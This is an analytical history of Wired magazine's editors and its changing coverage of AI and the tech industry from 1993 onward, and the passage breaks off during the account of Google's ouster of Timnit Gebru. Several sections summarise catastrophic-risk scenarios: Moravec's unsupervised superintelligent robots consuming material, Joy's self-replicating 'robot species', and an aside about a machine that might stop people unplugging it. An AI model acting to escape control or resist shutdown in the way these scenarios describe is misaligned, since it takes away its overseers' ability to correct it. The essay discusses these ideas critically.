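# Wired's editors and the magazine's changing view of AI, 1993 to 2026

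## Wired's seven editors and what they said the magazine was for

*Wired* is an American magazine about how new technology changes culture, business and politics. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, a couple who had earlier worked together on a technology magazine in Amsterdam, launched it in San Francisco in January 1993 to celebrate what they called the digital revolution. Today it has a reputation for adversarial reporting on the technology industry, and some people in that industry want it to have a new owner. Its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) may not have changed in the same way or at the same time.

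The founders controlled the company for about five years. In 1994 they opened HotWired, one of the first websites to carry original articles and advertising from big companies, and they later added books and foreign editions. In 1996 they tried twice to sell shares to the public and failed. That left them dependent on outside investors, who took control and broke up the business. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, bought the magazine in 1998 for $90 million. Lycos, a search company, bought the website, which Condé Nast acquired in 2006. Because the magazine and Wired.com had different owners for most of a decade, web articles from those years may not reflect what the magazine's editor wanted.

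| Editor | In charge | Changes in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Rossetto | 1993–1998 | Founding; monthly publication; HotWired |
| Katrina Heron | 1998–2001 | Condé Nast buys the magazine |
| Chris Anderson | 2001–2012 | Condé Nast buys back the website |
| Scott Dadich | 2013–2016 | First endorsement of a presidential candidate |
| Nicholas Thompson | 2017–2020 | Paywall on the website |
| Gideon Lichfield | 2021–2023 | US and UK newsrooms merge |
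| Katie Drummond | since August 2023 | Politics team; six print issues a year instead of twelve |

### Three attitudes that can move separately

Discussions of Wired's "attitude to technology" combine three separate attitudes. The first is toward technology companies, and whether the people who build and sell these products deserve admiration or scrutiny. The second is toward the promise of AI, meaning how much good the magazine's writers expect from machines that learn and reason. The third is toward catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills very many people or permanently escapes human control.

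These views don't necessarily go together. A reporter can distrust OpenAI, one of the AI labs (the companies and institutes that build the most capable models), and still expect its models to speed up medicine. The heads of several labs promise enormous benefits and also warn of extinction. Some of the labs' fiercest critics think the extinction warnings distract from present harms, the damage AI systems already do through biased decisions, surveillance and false information. So an editor could turn the magazine against the companies without anyone on the staff changing their mind about what AI will eventually do.

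An editor's stated purpose is also different from the editorial line, which is the attitude shown by what a publication covers and how. But editors hire the writers and choose the covers, so it helps to know what they thought the magazine was for.

### The digital revolution, 1993 to 2016

Rossetto founded Wired on the premise that the biggest story in the world was happening in computing and that the established press was missing it. "The Digital Revolution is whipping through our lives like a Bengali typhoon," he wrote in the first issue, when fewer than ten million people had an internet connection. He was a longtime libertarian who, as a college senior, had co-written a *New York Times Magazine* cover story on the movement. Fortune (2026) described him as preaching "a libertarian gospel of tech revolution". This outlook is usually called techno-optimism, the belief that new technology,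 left largely free, makes life better. Rossetto often held its strongest form, techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will remake society for the good.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor, had a looser idea of the job. He thought of himself as "a convener of interesting ideas" who started conversations in his circles and then printed them, according to the historian Fred Turner, a source for the Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?* Critics soon accused the magazine of boosterism and of being agnostic about politics. The second charge is hard to reconcile with promoting libertarianism, unless "politics" means only parties and elections.

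Rossetto still held this view in 2018, during the techlash, the turn of press and public opinion against large technology companies that began around 2016. He responded with an essay in Wired calling for "militant optimism". That October he opened the magazine's 25th anniversary event in San Francisco, where, according to Quartz's *Wired has always embraced the future*, he told the audience that the digital revolution was only the beginning. He said it would look like "schoolyard games" next to the revolutions still to come: "Neobiology, the energy revolution, space, blockchain, augmented intelligence."

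There is less on record about what Rossetto's two immediate successors thought the magazine was for. Heron edited it through the dot-com boom, when issues ran to 300 or 400 pages. David Karpf, a political communication scholar who has read through the magazine's archive, estimates that half of those pages were advertisements. Anderson's views are clearer because he was also at the 2018 event. Asked what he would change about the internet, he said he would change nothing, adding, "I think it's perfect just the way it is." He compared it to evolution, which has ups and downs but "trends up". His optimism was purer than Rossetto's because it left no need for militancy.

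Dadich was the first to say in print that the founders' view was flawed. On 18 August 2016 he endorsed Hillary Clinton for president. The magazine had written about politicians through five election cycles without endorsing one. Much of his editorial restated the founders' beliefs. The Washington Examiner's *Tech mag offers first-ever presidential endorsement* quotes him as saying that Wired valued "open systems, open markets, free people, free information, free inquiry". He called its politics "optimistic libertarianism" and presented the election as a choice between a future of scarcity and one of abundance. But he also conceded, in a passage quoted in CNN's *Wired makes first ever endorsement of Hillary Clinton* (2016), that the networks the founders had admired for having no hierarchy were now "just as good at concentrating wealth and influence" as the hierarchies they had replaced.

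The endorsement was the magazine's first openly partisan step, but Dadich's own words suggest that it didn't start a quarrel with Silicon Valley. "WIRED has never been neutral," he wrote, and he described the alignment he was declaring as "one shared by an overwhelming number of tech leaders". His objection to Clinton on technology was also the traditional one, that she seemed to favor encryption weak enough for the police to break.

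### After the election

Thompson took over in early 2017, weeks after Donald Trump won the election. Early on, he took the founders and Anderson to dinner in Oakland and asked what the magazine had meant to them. They talked a great deal about optimism. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2017), he said the founders thought stories about lost jobs and Facebook's effect on public debate were true, but that a reader could get lost in them and forget that science and technology keep improving life. Thompson said he wanted to "embrace the core optimism" but "reject the BS", including the conflicts of interest that arise when technology writers become venture capitalists. After that election, he found it very hard to be optimistic about the part technology companies play in society.

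So Thompson already separated two of the attitudes, as he was hopeful about technology but doubtful about the firms. In an interview with Bilton (2017), *With truth and science under attack*, he explained that Wired began as "a magazine for outsiders", but the people it wrote about had since become powerful insiders. That changed what kind of magazine Wired could be, and he considered working out the consequences one of his most important tasks. Asked which topics he wanted to own, he named fake news first, then digital security and privacy. He wanted Wired to push the industry "so that more good happens", which is the role of a friendly critic.

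Lichfield, who arrived from *MIT Technology Review* in March 2021 and later wrote Wired's rules on the use of generative AI, made the most deliberate attempt to restate the magazine's purpose. In a January 2022 essay he asked what it meant to edit "a publication born to celebrate technology" when so many people demonize it. MediaPost's *'Wired' Merges U.S., U.K. Editions, Enhances Coverage Of International Tech Challenges* reports his answer, which was that optimists and pessimists both miss the point because people bring about change and technology does not do it alone. He argued that the mistake of the previous thirty years had been to think "tech itself was the solution", and that it would be "equally wrong to treat tech as the problem". Wired would instead cover challenges such as climate change, health care, global security and the future of democracy, with technology as one of the things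 people bring to them. This position is sensible, but almost any serious general magazine could adopt it, and it gave Wired's older readers little to get excited about.

Drummond's account of the magazine's purpose is the most pointed since Rossetto's. In August 2025 she told Darcy (2025), in *WIRED for the Moment*, that the Wired of earlier years had been "a chronicler (and too often a champion)" of an industry that floated above politics, or wanted to appear to, but that "the jig is up." In her view, technology companies and political leaders now formed a single center of power, so reporters could not cover Meta without following AI regulation, lobbying and Mark Zuckerberg's turn toward Trump, or cover consumer electronics without watching tariffs. She described the story of the period as the "United States' authoritarian turn, aided and abetted by the tech industry's complicity." Under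 her, Wired devoted a whole issue to politics for the first time, which CBS News' *WIRED looks at future risks of tech influence* attributes to concern about the industry's alignment with Trump.

She does not present this as a break with the magazine's past. In *Champion of a Better Future*, she told Basu that Wired "champions a better future", a phrase any of her predecessors might have used. When Darcy asked where she found optimism, she pointed to people in technology doing "novel, subversive, transformational things", and then to her second passport.

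### The quarrel over what Wired is for

The complaint that Wired has lost its enthusiasm predates its DOGE coverage. Om Malik, a technology journalist who later became a venture investor, made it in *Is Optimism Wired or Tired?* (2024), on the magazine's 31st birthday. He wrote that finding Wired in the 1990s had been like finding his own *Rolling Stone*, but that he now had to dig for anything that stirred him and mostly found the dark side of technology. Malik accepted that general newspapers would reflect their readers' sense that technology had wronged them. He was puzzled by the same mood in a publication devoted to technology, whose writers, he thought, "have to be biased toward optimism". He considered himself an optimist who was never blind to the perils.

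Malik's readers answered him well. One, a subscriber since nearly the first year, had kept old issues to see how the predicted revolutions turned out, such as the internet spreading democracy and hydrogen saving the climate. This reader thought so much of this had disappointed by 2016 that Wired "HAD to start reporting on the dark side". Another reader on Om.co thought optimism was beside the point and objected that the new criticism felt shallow, like "cheap shots" from people who did not understand the technology. The second objection is the more serious one, and neither Malik nor the later critics developed it.

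In March 2026 one of Wired's critics proposed to buy it. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, posted a thread on X saying that he used to read Wired cover to cover and that it now ran "speciously-sourced gossip columns that feel like Gawker 2.0". Peter Thiel, the founder of Founders Fund, had paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker Media in 2016, when Drummond was an editor at Gizmodo, one of its sites. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, supported the idea in *Trae Stephens Wants to Buy Wired. He's Right*. By Tan's account, Stephens ended the thread by proposing to buy the magazine, without giving a price or a timeline. Tan argued that Wired still had good reporters and needed an owner who would change the people they answer to. In his view, the magazine's coverage started from the idea that Silicon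 Valley was "a power center to be policed", when reporters should have been trying to make sense of it as new territory.

Tan's evidence is a handful of examples:

- The February 2026 cover story was about a "gay tech mafia".
- A job advertisement for a politics correspondent used the phrase "tech oligarchs".
- Wired's list of the most dangerous people on the internet in 2025 included Elon Musk, Trump and Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, and left out Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.
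- The magazine published articles under the name of a freelancer who turned out to be an invention, with text written by AI, and then removed them.

Some of these criticisms are justified, especially the last. But they are selected examples, and Tan also gives counterexamples. The list of dangerous people included Salt Typhoon, a hacking group run by the Chinese state. In September 2024, a year into Drummond's editorship, Wired ran a long profile of Stephens by Steven Levy that Tan calls fair.

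Tan's idea of good journalism explains much of the disagreement. His model is a 2011 Wired article about an Indian scientist's reversible male contraceptive. Stephens remembered it for the better part of a decade, and Founders Fund then invested in a company developing something similar. Tan concludes that great technology journalism creates the "conditions for investment and progress". Readers who are not investors may want other things from a magazine, such as reporting on what Anduril sells and to whom. Stephens and Tan run institutions that Wired covers, so they have an obvious interest in gentler coverage. But even Karpf, who calls Tan a clown and thinks the magazine has never been better, agrees with him that it has "decisively moved away from its 90s techno-optimist roots".

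Drummond gave her best-known reply to such critics in a *New York Times* profile by Katie Robertson, published on 17 March 2026 and excerpted in *How Drummond has remade Wired* (Roush, 2026). She said that anyone who still did not understand why Wired covers politics was "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot". In May she discussed the subject again with Newcomer (2026) in *WIRED's Editor on Elon, Trump & Silicon Valley's War on the Press*, a podcast interview about why people like Thiel and Stephens might want to buy or dismantle the magazine.

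Drummond is right on the narrow point. Wired's reporters revealed that Musk's staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body of Trump's second term, had direct access to the US Treasury's payment systems. It would be strange for a technology magazine to leave that story to others. Wired was political from the start, despite Musk's complaint that it "went from being about technology" to being far-left propaganda. Rossetto's politics happened to suit the people he wrote about. Drummond makes the same mistake as Musk when she describes the old Wired as the chronicler of an industry above politics.

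Drummond defends political reporting, but she does not answer Malik's question about why a technology magazine no longer made him excited about science and invention. A magazine could expose DOGE in one article and convey the wonder of a new vaccine in the next. Her phrase "too often a champion" suggests that she gave up some of the enthusiasm on purpose. *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the magazine had more than 500,000 paying subscribers by June 2026. That figure shows that many people will pay for Drummond's version of the magazine, but not whether its coverage is fair.

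### How little the editors said about AI

All of these statements call for some caution. Several are retrospective. Thompson reported in 2017 what the founders thought their magazine had been about in 1993, and Drummond described a Wired that other people had edited. Several are also sales pitches, and an editor who needs subscribers has reason to make the magazine's purpose sound urgent. Thompson told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that he meant to align editorial incentives with the business, which was moving toward paid content. Drummond told Darcy that hard-hitting reporting was the safer business because a language model cannot replicate it but can reduce lifestyle articles to a bulleted list.

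The larger gap is that the editors said little about AI. Rossetto mentioned "augmented intelligence" as the last item in a list. Thompson told Bilton that AI and machine learning had "exploded in a way that we didn't understand", then moved on to the iPad. Drummond brought up AI with Darcy as something for governments to regulate, a possible target for Trump and a threat to publishers. In these remarks the editors said a good deal about companies and power, but almost nothing about how much good they expected AI to do, and they did not mention catastrophic risk. The starkest sentence about AI in the quarrel over Wired's lost optimism came from Malik, the optimist, who wrote that it "most likely will put an end to the world as we know it" and gave this as a reason for hope.

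## What Wired published about AI from 1993 to 2016

Wired's writers said far more about AI than its editors did. In the magazine's first three years, the writers told general readers that machines would overtake humans, perhaps within those readers' lifetimes, and mostly treated this as thrilling.

### Robots as successors, 1994 and 1995

In October 1994, under Rossetto, Ed Regis published "Meet the Extropians", about a group of Californians who hoped to live indefinitely and move their minds into computers. They were early transhumanists, people who want to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. Regis had attended their first conference, in Sunnyvale, where the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the keynote speech that robots would inevitably replace humans. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history of the movement, Regis's article made the group much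 better known. The Extropians also believed that a market without a state would produce order by itself, a view close to Rossetto's own politics.

Wired's June 1995 issue carried an interview with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who expected machines to become more intelligent than people within a few decades. The headline was "Singular Visionary", according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. Below it, the magazine wrote that Vinge believed machines were "about to rule the human race as humans have ruled the animal kingdom".

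That October, Wired ran a feature on Moravec, *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), which reported his forecast that robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace people as the dominant form of life. According to the subtitle, Moravec wasn't worried because "the Robots Will Love Us", but the article was darker, and one of its scenarios is hard to reconcile with that claim. In that passage, which Elon University preserved, companies move their robot factories into space, where they can work efficiently and do dangerous research. One company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running without supervision. The result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which turns all the material around it into more machines and becomes a big problem for the pampered humans who have retired on Earth. Moravec's consolation was that the robots would remember people as their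 ancestors.

Wired covered catastrophic risk from early on, but without alarm. It was more hostile to Kirkpatrick Sale, who expected industrial society to collapse and had written a sympathetic book about the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The June 1995 issue called Vinge a visionary, but it also carried a 3,500-word review by Jon Katz dismissing Sale as a "Luddite wannabe" and a 5,500-word interview in which Kevin Kelly bet Sale $1,000 that industrial society would not collapse by 2020. Karpf, who has read all of Kelly's interviews for Wired, found no other in which Kelly asked a hostile question. Vinge and Sale both forecast something terrible for ordinary people, but Wired's editors seem to have minded Sale's wish to stop the machines more than either man's forecast.

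### Bill Joy's warning, April 2000

The major exception was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," the cover story of the April 2000 issue, published under Heron. Wired's readers could not easily dismiss its author, Bill Joy, as a Luddite, because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had been the main designer of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system.

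Joy's argument began with computing power. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the short talk that grew into the essay, Joy (2000) predicted that by 2029 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. He thought this would turn genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) into branches of computing, and that people would design an organism or a device on a screen. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that the barrier to entry would fall until it "finally disappears completely".

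Joy also thought that the products of these fields, such as engineered germs, tiny machines and robots, could copy themselves and spread. A flu virus takes over part of the body to make more flu, whereas a bomb explodes once and a factory has to build the next one. The harm from something that copies itself can therefore grow far beyond the original act, and nobody can undo the release.

Joy then asked who could start such a process. Nuclear weapons need uranium processing and rare expertise, which in practice restricts them to governments. Of the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them" (quoted in Markoff, 2000). He told Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) that managing many companies with the means to cause disaster would be difficult but conceivable, while giving every person in the world those means was unacceptable. He gave different answers about where the disaster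 would come from. He told Salon that he feared "crazy people" and wasn't worried about commercial companies, but he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen outcome.

Joy did not believe that better defenses could solve the problem, because defenders must stop every virus, including those they have never seen, while an attacker has to succeed only once. He compared this to needing a perfect immune system. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics, and others would need a way to verify that they followed them.

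This argument doesn't fit AI well. Joy feared that superintelligent machines would compete with people for resources, a danger that comes from what the machines can do, whether or not a malicious person is involved. He connected this fear to the rest of his argument by supposing that an intelligent robot could copy itself, so that it would be "only a small step to a robot species". But easy access to knowledge and self-replication don't show that such a machine will exist or that it will be hostile. For those claims he relied on technologists such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepted much of the forecast that Platt had reported in 1995 and was appalled by it.

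Salon asked Joy about Moravec's view that people should be proud to create their successors. Joy replied that humans had long ago stopped living by Darwinian rules. He said societies choose to keep a safety net even though business might be more efficient if the poor starved, and he thought they could make a similar choice about technology.

The first reactions were mixed. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. This is a fair point about doomsayers in general, but it doesn't address Joy's reasons for thinking these technologies are different. Joy sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and got about 25 replies, all supportive. Kurzweil answered in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that the way to handle them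 was with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### Had Joy forgotten about society?

The fullest reply came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, his co-author on a recent book about the social side of information. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that Joy had tunnel vision, because he followed each technology forward as if nothing else would happen in the meantime and then said he could find nothing to slow it down. As a cautionary example, they cited R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 predicted household nuclear power and cars running on a reactor the size of a typewriter. Langer had left out military interests, money, protest and regulation.

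Their best example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought the crops were unstoppable. Within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and American consumers had thrown the industry into confusion. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn got into the food supply.

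They answered the fear of self-replication by arguing that any new organism or device depends on its surroundings, which people can alter, as they did with sanitation and the reporting of diseases. A virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and so can no longer spread. The first artificial replicators would be too fragile to work outside carefully controlled conditions.

This reply works well against Joy on nanotechnology, since self-replicating nanomachines existed only as designs and simulations in 2001 and still haven't arrived. It works much less well against his central point, that individuals would be able to do great harm without a laboratory. The crop companies were vulnerable because they were publicly known and had customers and shareholders. A boycott can't stop a lone person with a grudge and a cheap machine. Brown and Duguid also relied on scientists in competing laboratories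 to watch one another, which wouldn't help if people could work without a laboratory. To answer Joy, they needed to show that laboratories would still be necessary, or that society could find and stop individuals too. They began to argue the second by pointing out that cures for computer viruses spread over the same networks as the infections.

Brown and Duguid's treatment of AI has aged worst. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as it had ever been from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots' conversational skills were profoundly limited. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 had settled on a score of zero out of five for the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans. They criticized others for extending trends into the future, but they assumed that the limitations of existing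 machines would last. Computers now converse fluently on almost any subject, which removes one of Brown and Duguid's main reasons for calm, though it doesn't make Joy right about a robot species.

The two sides were also closer than they seemed in the quarrel. Joy told Walker that society lacked the institutions to make such decisions and would have to develop new ones, and Brown and Duguid ended by calling for "radically new institutions". Relinquishment would itself have been a drastic social response. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the new institutions should forbid some research and whether they could be created in time. Brown and Duguid had a good reason to resist haste, because they feared that exaggerating the threat would make people treat civil liberties as an expendable luxury.

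### What one essay can show about a magazine

Joy's essay shows that Wired did more than cheer for technology before Trump won an election. Heron put the essay, which warned of human extinction, on the cover. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where Joy had given the original talk in October 1999, could not at first publish it in its bulletin because of an agreement he had made with Wired. That suggests the editors thought it was valuable.

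But Joy's essay appeared two years after Rossetto left, so it doesn't change the record of the magazine under its founder. It also combined alarm about catastrophe with high hopes for the technology and little hostility toward the industry. Joy worked for a technology company, expected "enormously wonderful wealth creation" and placed most of the danger outside the companies. Brown and Duguid, who called Wired an "enjoyable cheerleader" for the digital elite, thought its move from cheering to warning was an important moment. They added that both rested on the assumption that technology decides where society goes.

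One essay by a famous guest is weak evidence of an editorial line, because editors often print such pieces to start an argument. If Heron had wanted a change of direction, staff writers would probably have pursued Joy's question in the following years, but none of Wired's best-known AI articles of the next decade did. For its fifteenth anniversary in March 2008, the magazine revisited the essay in a piece by Lucas Graves, "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer". Graves reported that the three technologies had not reached the point Joy's scenario required.

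### "The End of Theory", 2008

Three months later the editor himself made a much bolder argument, in an essay called "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete." It ran in the July 2008 issue, which, as Downes noted, had "The End of Science" on its cover. Anderson started from Google, which had come to dominate advertising by applying mathematics to huge amounts of data, without any theory of why people click on one thing and not another. He thought science could work the same way, and wrote, in a sentence quoted by The Philosophers' Magazine, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Scientists traditionally propose a model of what causes what and then test it. Anderson argued that with enough data they could skip the model and let computers search for patterns.

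The main objection is that large datasets are full of meaningless patterns. Suppose a database has 1,000 unrelated variables, which form about 500,000 pairs. A standard test with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly identify about 25,000 of those pairs as related. More observations of the same variables make real connections easier to detect, but each new variable adds more false ones. In *Big data*, Succi and Coveney (2019) cite a mathematical proof that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as a dataset grows. Their comic example is the close match between the number of people who drown in pools and the number of films Nicolas Cage appears in. Someone needs an idea of what causes drowning to know that this match can be ignored.

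Succi and Coveney's second objection was that more data can reduce uncertainty very slowly. In simple cases, four times as many measurements halve the error. But in turbulence or financial markets, one event affects the next, and extreme events are common. Halving the error in some of the statistics that describe these extremes may take 256 times as much data. More data still helps in principle, but there may never be enough.

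A third complaint came from Peter Norvig, Google's research director. Anderson's essay had attributed to him the line "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called this a silly statement that he had not made and did not agree with. Wired's fact-checkers had asked him about a similar line, and he had sent back a correction that contradicted what the magazine then printed. Norvig pointed out that even a spelling corrector that learns from data needs a model, such as the assumption that small typing errors are more likely than large ones. When he later asked Anderson about the essay, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction."

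Anderson did notice something important, as Norvig acknowledged. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 contest it far surpassed earlier systems, and according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) it doesn't derive its answers from a compact theory of how proteins fold. That is close to what Anderson promised, but AlphaFold 2 didn't rely on data alone, because its designers built in geometric reasoning and information about evolution. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, add that curing neurological diseases requires knowledge of the whole folding process as well as the final shape. A machine can predict very well without giving scientists the explanation they want. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), an early reply from Princeton, was more accurate in expecting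 theory and experiment to advance together.

This essay is better evidence of Wired's editorial line than Joy's is, because the editor wrote it and put its claim on the cover. It shows extreme optimism about what computers could do with data, and no interest in what might go wrong. Anderson's later admission complicates this, since he was evidently willing to print more optimism than he felt.

### AI in the warehouse, 2010 to 2014

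Steven Levy was more careful in "The AI Revolution Is On", published in December 2010, also under Anderson. He opened in the warehouses of the online shop Diapers.com, where the goods seemed to be shelved at random. The robots that fetched them could find everything, so no person needed to understand the layout. Levy used this to explain what had changed in AI. Early researchers had tried to reproduce human reasoning with logical rules and had largely failed. Their successors had succeeded by using statistics and large amounts of data to perform particular tasks, and people used the results every day without thinking of them as AI. Levy was right, and his claim was easier to check than Moravec's about robots or Anderson's about a new science, because it described the present.

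Kevin Kelly made the grander forecasts. In "Better Than Human: Why Robots Will — And Must — Take Our Jobs," published in December 2012 as Dadich was taking over from Anderson, he predicted that machines would replace 70 percent of existing occupations before the end of the century, and he told readers to welcome it. Kelly pointed out that two hundred years earlier about 70 percent of American workers had lived on farms, and that automation had since eliminated almost all of their jobs. Their descendants had moved into occupations that no farmer could have imagined, and he expected the same thing to happen again. He thought people would do well if they learned to work alongside robots. The farming example shows that an economy can survive an enormous loss of jobs over two centuries, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to a worker who loses a job at fifty. The argument also assumes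 that people will keep finding work that machines can't do better.

In October 2014, when Dadich was editor, Kelly explained why AI had begun to work in "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World". Graphics chips, developed for video games, had made it cheap to do many calculations at once. The internet had produced vast collections of data that machines could learn from. And researchers had improved the algorithms for deep learning, which trains many layers of simple connected units to recognize increasingly complex patterns. Kelly thought AI would become a utility like electricity and that the next 10,000 startups would add AI to existing products.

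This was a good explanation and, for business, a good forecast. Kelly was less accurate about which kind of AI would matter. He expected mostly narrow specialists, but the chatbots that later made AI famous are generalists. He did foresee that a few companies would dominate, because a service with more users gets more data, improves and attracts still more users. Kelly presented this as a feature of the new landscape, whereas a later Wired writer would probably have built the article around it.

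### OpenAI and Obama, 2016

In April 2016 Cade Metz, a staff writer, published "Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free". Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded OpenAI four months earlier as a nonprofit that would share its research. Metz reported that researchers had turned down enormous offers from larger companies to join OpenAI. He wrote that the founders feared a powerful AI might do great harm, especially if a single company controlled it, and thought the best protection was to give the technology to as many people as possible.

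Joy had argued almost the opposite, that some powers are too dangerous to give to everybody. Metz cited a similar objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that if a button could do terrible things to the world, nobody should want to give it to everyone. Metz also noted that OpenAI might not release everything it made. He still wrote about the project with excitement, as his title suggests, but a Wired reporter was now treating catastrophic risk as a reason to question a company's plans.

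That autumn Barack Obama guest-edited the November issue and discussed AI in an interview with Dadich and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama expected great benefits from specialized AI, which was already in use, and thought a general AI that could outthink people at everything was a long way off. He worried mostly about the specialized kind. A program built to maximize profits might bring down the stock market, and one built to break into nuclear missile control systems could be very dangerous if it taught itself to do the job well. He said his advice to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and worry more about hostile people breaking into important systems. He thought most Americans were more concerned about losing their jobs to machines. He also wanted the government to fund AI research so that a few companies would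 not set its direction alone.

Obama's hostile hackers resemble Joy's dangerous individuals, but Obama proposed better defenses, while Joy had proposed giving up the research. Obama was relaxed about machines escaping human control. Ito said a few people thought general AI had a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years, but that it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that someone should stay "close to the power cord". Neither Dadich nor Ito asked him whether a machine clever enough to be a threat would stop anyone from unplugging it.

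## What Wired published about AI companies and AI risk since 2017

Wired's best-known investigation under Thompson was about Facebook and had little to do with AI, but Wired's writers later reported on AI companies in much the same way.

### Fifty-one people at Facebook

Thompson himself wrote *Inside the Two Years that Shook Facebook* with Fred Vogelstein, a contributing editor, and it appeared on 12 February 2018. The article described how a "confused, defensive social media giant steered itself into a disaster" (Thompson and Vogelstein, 2018). According to The New Yorker, they had interviewed 51 current and former Facebook employees. Newser's *Facebook had a rough year* recounts that one of them asked for phones to be turned off so that Facebook couldn't detect that his was near the reporter's.

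The 11,000-word article covered the period around the 2016 election. Its main finding, as Fortune (2018) summarized it, was that executives repeatedly failed to understand how crooks, and later Russian operatives, were misusing the platform. They were also unable or unwilling to see what Facebook was doing to the news business. Days before the election, Roger McNamee, an early mentor of Mark Zuckerberg, had warned him and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, in an email: "I am disappointed. I am embarrassed. I am ashamed."

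For an April 2019 sequel, Thompson and Vogelstein spoke to 65 current and former employees, and Sandberg commented on the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, as Boing Boing's *Facebook's '15 months of Fresh Hell' detailed deliciously by WIRED* (2019) noted. With so many sources, the reporters could check one person's story against another's and didn't depend on the goodwill of any top executive. But readers had to trust the reporters about the anonymous sources.

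The 2018 article was still friendly criticism. According to its subtitle, it would also explain how Zuckerberg "is trying to fix it all".

### Superhuman AI as a myth, 2017

Nothing similar had happened to Wired's coverage of AI. In April 2017, a few months after Thompson took over, Kevin Kelly published an essay arguing against the idea that machines would become more intelligent than people. It first ran in Backchannel, a technology publication that Condé Nast owned and Wired absorbed. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* summarizes his thesis as the claim that superhuman AI is a myth unsupported by evidence.

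Kelly offered five "heresies". First, intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Second, people don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either. Third, cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials. Fourth, the dimensions of intelligence are finite. Fifth, progress requires more than intelligence.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that superintelligence could still arrive even if all five heresies were true. A machine would only need to outperform us, which doesn't require thinking like a person or having unlimited intelligence. The reply used baseball as an example to answer the first heresy. Playing center field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major league center fielder is better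 at it than the essay's author because they beat him at each one.

One commenter correctly objected that we know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. Kelly's argument still fails, because we can see without a full list that machines are overtaking people at one kind of mental work after another, which is how Princeton CITP expected it to happen. Kelly's last heresy is stronger. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for some experiments to finish, which could slow the sudden leap in technology that some forecasters expected, but that is no reason to think the machine would be safe.

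In Thompson's first fourteen months, Wired published both a long indictment of a technology company and an essay against worrying about superintelligence, so criticism of companies and fear of AI did not begin in the magazine at the same time.

### AI as an instrument of tyranny, 2018

In October 2018, Thompson printed an alarming article about the AI rivalry between the United States and China, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", which he wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *AI, AI, Oh…*, they called AI in China "an incredibly powerful enabler of authoritarian rule" and asked whether "the arc of the digital revolution" was "bending toward tyranny".

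Rossetto had promised that the digital revolution would free people from governments, and now the magazine's editor was asking whether it would give governments more control over them. Despite the article's headline, the danger it described came from governments using AI that worked as intended, and from two powers cutting themselves off from each other. The article was not about machines escaping human control, which had frightened Bill Joy in 2000.

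### Google's critics and Rotterdam's algorithm

Under Lichfield, Wired combined the two kinds of coverage. On 8 June 2021 Tom Simonite published "What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru". Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI group. Gebru was known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men.

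The dispute began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, which now run chatbots. Google's reviewers objected to it in a process that Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* calls "somewhat strange". Gebru said that Google had fired her and meant it as a message to other employees not to speak up. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research, told staff that she had issued an ultimatum and threatened to resign. Mitchell, whom the paper lists as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", also lost her job.

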